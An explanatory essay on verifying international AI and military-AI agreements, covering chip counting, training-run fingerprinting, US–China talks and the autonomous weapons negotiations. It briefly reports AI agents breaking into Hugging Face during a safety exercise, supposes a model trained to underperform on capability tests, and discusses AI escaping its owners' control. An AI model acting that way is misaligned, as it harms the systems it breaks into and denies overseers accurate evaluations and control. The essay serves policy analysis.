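Limits on trained models look least promising. Anthropic's Mythos, a model released to few users in 2026, is good at finding weaknesses in software, an ability that can help a bank repair its systems or an army break into an enemy's.

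Limits on particular military uses avoid the problem of inspecting civilian companies, but they are also hard to check. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval before it attacks may be identical to one that does not, apart from its software. Armies could change that software after an inspection.

### Chips compared with bomb material

Many proposals focus on chips because, like the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, they are essential and hard to make. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few factories can produce. The largest data centres, like the plants that make bomb material, are few and visible because they need heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

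The comparison with nuclear material fails once a developer has trained a model. If someone removes 25 kg of uranium from a store, the next count will show that it is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Counting chips can therefore help show who can train a new model, but not who has a copy of an existing one.

The amount of computing a cheater needs also falls as AI developers find ways to train equally capable models with less, so a fixed limit becomes weaker over time. By contrast, the IAEA has used the same figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades because physics largely determines how much a bomb requires.

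*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. This difference may matter less than it seems, because the OPCW already inspects commercial chemical plants. The civilian use of data centres is a bigger problem for inspectors. One data centre may hold bank records, medical research and a company's most valuable software, and its chips can switch from permitted to forbidden work without anyone moving them.

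A chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A cap on each country's chips would need similar rules for rented computing power.

### Early lessons from other treaties

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that the difficulties of checking large training runs need not be worse than those nuclear inspectors had already managed, if governments and researchers prepared in advance.

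On secrecy, he pointed out that nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. AI companies might accept inspectors too, if researchers could develop ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. He roughly estimated that inspections would cost no more than what countries already accept for nuclear safeguards, provided the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres.

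Baker also advised governments to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all followed weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems. But at most a few known attempts at serious cheating tested them, and the record would not include undiscovered violations. His study also covers only verification, and good inspections did not save New START. He noted that governments might be less willing to pay for AI inspections while AI security remained a low priority.

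Wasil and colleagues suggested, based on their five case studies, that an AI agreement might attract members by sharing safe uses of the technology, as the NPT does with nuclear energy. They also noted that the IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and thought an AI body would likewise have to balance the leading powers against other countries.

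Sharing benefits is harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear energy. A country can receive reactor fuel under inspection and return it after use. A country that receives an AI model's weights can copy them and remove many of the model's safety restrictions. Access to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers would be safer, but the supplier could cut it off.

### How could inspectors check a training run?

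Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which Baker's study builds on. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would later collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced each fingerprint. They could rerun short parts of the training to check the developer's answer.

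Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of picking at least one of the 10,000. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to about 26 percent. The calculation holds only if the country has declared all its chips and cannot alter their records. A hidden data centre would escape this check, as Iraq's undeclared work escaped early nuclear safeguards.

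*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent kinds of check, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers.

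| Method | What exists now | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Satellites that can find large data centres | Their location and rough size |
| Chip registers | Sales and export records, but no international register | How much computing a country has |
| Counting chips on site | Similar inspections for missiles and nuclear material | The building's layout and security |
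| Security features in chips | Some commercial features, unproven against a government that owns the chips | Little if they work; possibly a way in if they do not |
| Devices attached to chips | Early research | Patterns of use, or the data itself if someone tampers with them |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Research methods, untested under a treaty | Training data and techniques, unless inspectors use a secure facility |
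| Interviews and whistleblowers | Experience from other kinds of inspection | Whatever the employee knows |

The worst leak from an AI inspection would do more damage than the worst leak under most earlier agreements. An inspection device that leaked a model's weights would give the recipient the model itself, while a missile inspector who learns how a warhead works still does not have a warhead.

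These methods could show how much training took place, but not how dangerous the resulting model is. Fujimoto and Benz note that treaty inspectors have relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against agreed standards. No comparable test can reliably show that an AI model will not cause harm. Researchers are studying the internal workings of models, but this work has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept.

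Inspectors can test a model for particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Baker gave the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain score on such a test. But rivals would also learn from the test how well the model could attack them, and a developer might train the model to score below its true ability.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, compared several possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and examined how governments could check compliance with each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI could kill everyone, went further that year by publishing a draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone whose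 chips had more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to place them under monitoring.

The two thresholds fit together. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. A run at the limit would therefore need

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds on one chip

or about 29 days on 1,000 chips. On 16 chips it would take about five years, which explains why the draft can leave smaller groups of chips alone. But if better methods made training ten times more efficient, 16 chips could do the equivalent work in six months.

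The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient. This rule is probably the hardest to verify, because researchers can develop ideas on small computers or on paper. The draft's supporters acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese officials treated American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

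This promise has no verification, but it requires little of either side, since neither is known to want a machine to make that decision. It also allows AI to influence what the human sees. The US military's plan for connecting its forces uses AI to sort and analyse information, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the plan includes nuclear command and communications.

Interest in broader talks revived in 2026 after the release of Mythos. That September, China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses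 President Trump's term "super intelligence" instead of AI.

The next exchange was due in November, on the 27th according to Taiwan's United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen before that date. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump also announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

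The incident channel resembles the accident agreements of the 1970s, but an AI incident is harder to define than a missile launch. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state media commentary, also called for the two sides to agree on reporting deadlines and on what happens if one fails to report.

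An incident in July 2026 shows why deadlines for explaining an attack may be difficult to meet. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company realised about a week after the attack ended that its agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, the US government could not have explained the attack in time because it would not have known the cause.

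The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, might eventually help. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and has no legal force. No other government signed it, so it does not restrain any other country.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

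Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further human decisions. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed them since 2014. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

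About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so the talks ended without a binding agreement (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

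Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the current talks, as Canada did with landmines. In October, 163 countries backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. But a treaty without the main military powers would not bind the armies most likely to use these weapons, and some countries left the mine ban when they were threatened by an enemy that had not joined.

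Drones that can find their own targets are much more useful to armies than the blinding lasers the convention banned, particularly in Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A ban would probably be easier to keep if it covered weapons that armies themselves do not trust, such as those that cannot be switched off after launch.

### Can negotiators keep up?

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | Took effect |
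|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 1969 | 1972 | 1972 |
| INF | 1980 | 1987 | 1988 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive test ban | 1994 | 1996 | Never |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 |
| New START | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
| Autonomous weapons | 2014 | – | – |

AI can change a great deal in the time it takes to write a treaty. SALT I took two and a half years to negotiate. Chinese officials at the Geneva talks saw runaway AI as a distant concern, and the attack on Hugging Face came only 26 months later.

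The two fastest treaties in the table had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. The mine ban's supporters went ahead without the countries that objected most, and New START's negotiators could reuse methods from START I. New START's example supports Baker's advice to build a small inspection system early, because later negotiators could copy it.

An agreement could also let a technical body change the thresholds without a new treaty. Wasil and colleagues recommend strong technical expertise inside any AI institution for this reason. But parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took about 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to add the Novichok agents to their list. For a technical body to act faster, governments would have to give up some control over rules that affect their own military power.

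### Narrow limits or broad ones?

The record better supports narrow agreements in the near future. Rivals have most easily kept promises about weapons they valued little, and rules for avoiding accidents have often survived bad relations. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early to limit military AI and recommend measures to build confidence first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

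But an incident channel does not slow the development of dangerous systems. If the main risk is that a company loses control of a very capable model, messaging Beijing afterwards may help little. Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Supporters of broad limits can also point out that rivals have sometimes given up weapons they valued highly, as they did under START I. Their best argument is that a government that secretly trains an AI system it cannot control may harm itself, whereas secretly building an extra missile gives it an advantage.

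Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much depends on this. The table reuses the earlier invented example of a deal without inspectors and changes only how much, out of a possible 10, the state tempted to cheat expects to get from a conflict once it has the weapon.

| What the state expects | Value of conflict with the weapon | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon wins everything | 10 | 64% |
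| The original example | 9 | 42% |
| The weapon may turn on its owner | 7 | None |

Higher stakes can make an agreement easier or harder to reach. If both governments think advanced AI will probably escape their control, neither has much reason to cheat. But if they think the winner of a race to build it will dominate the loser, even a small secret project matters, and they will need better monitoring than anyone can yet provide. In November 2026, the day after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent still described keeping America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
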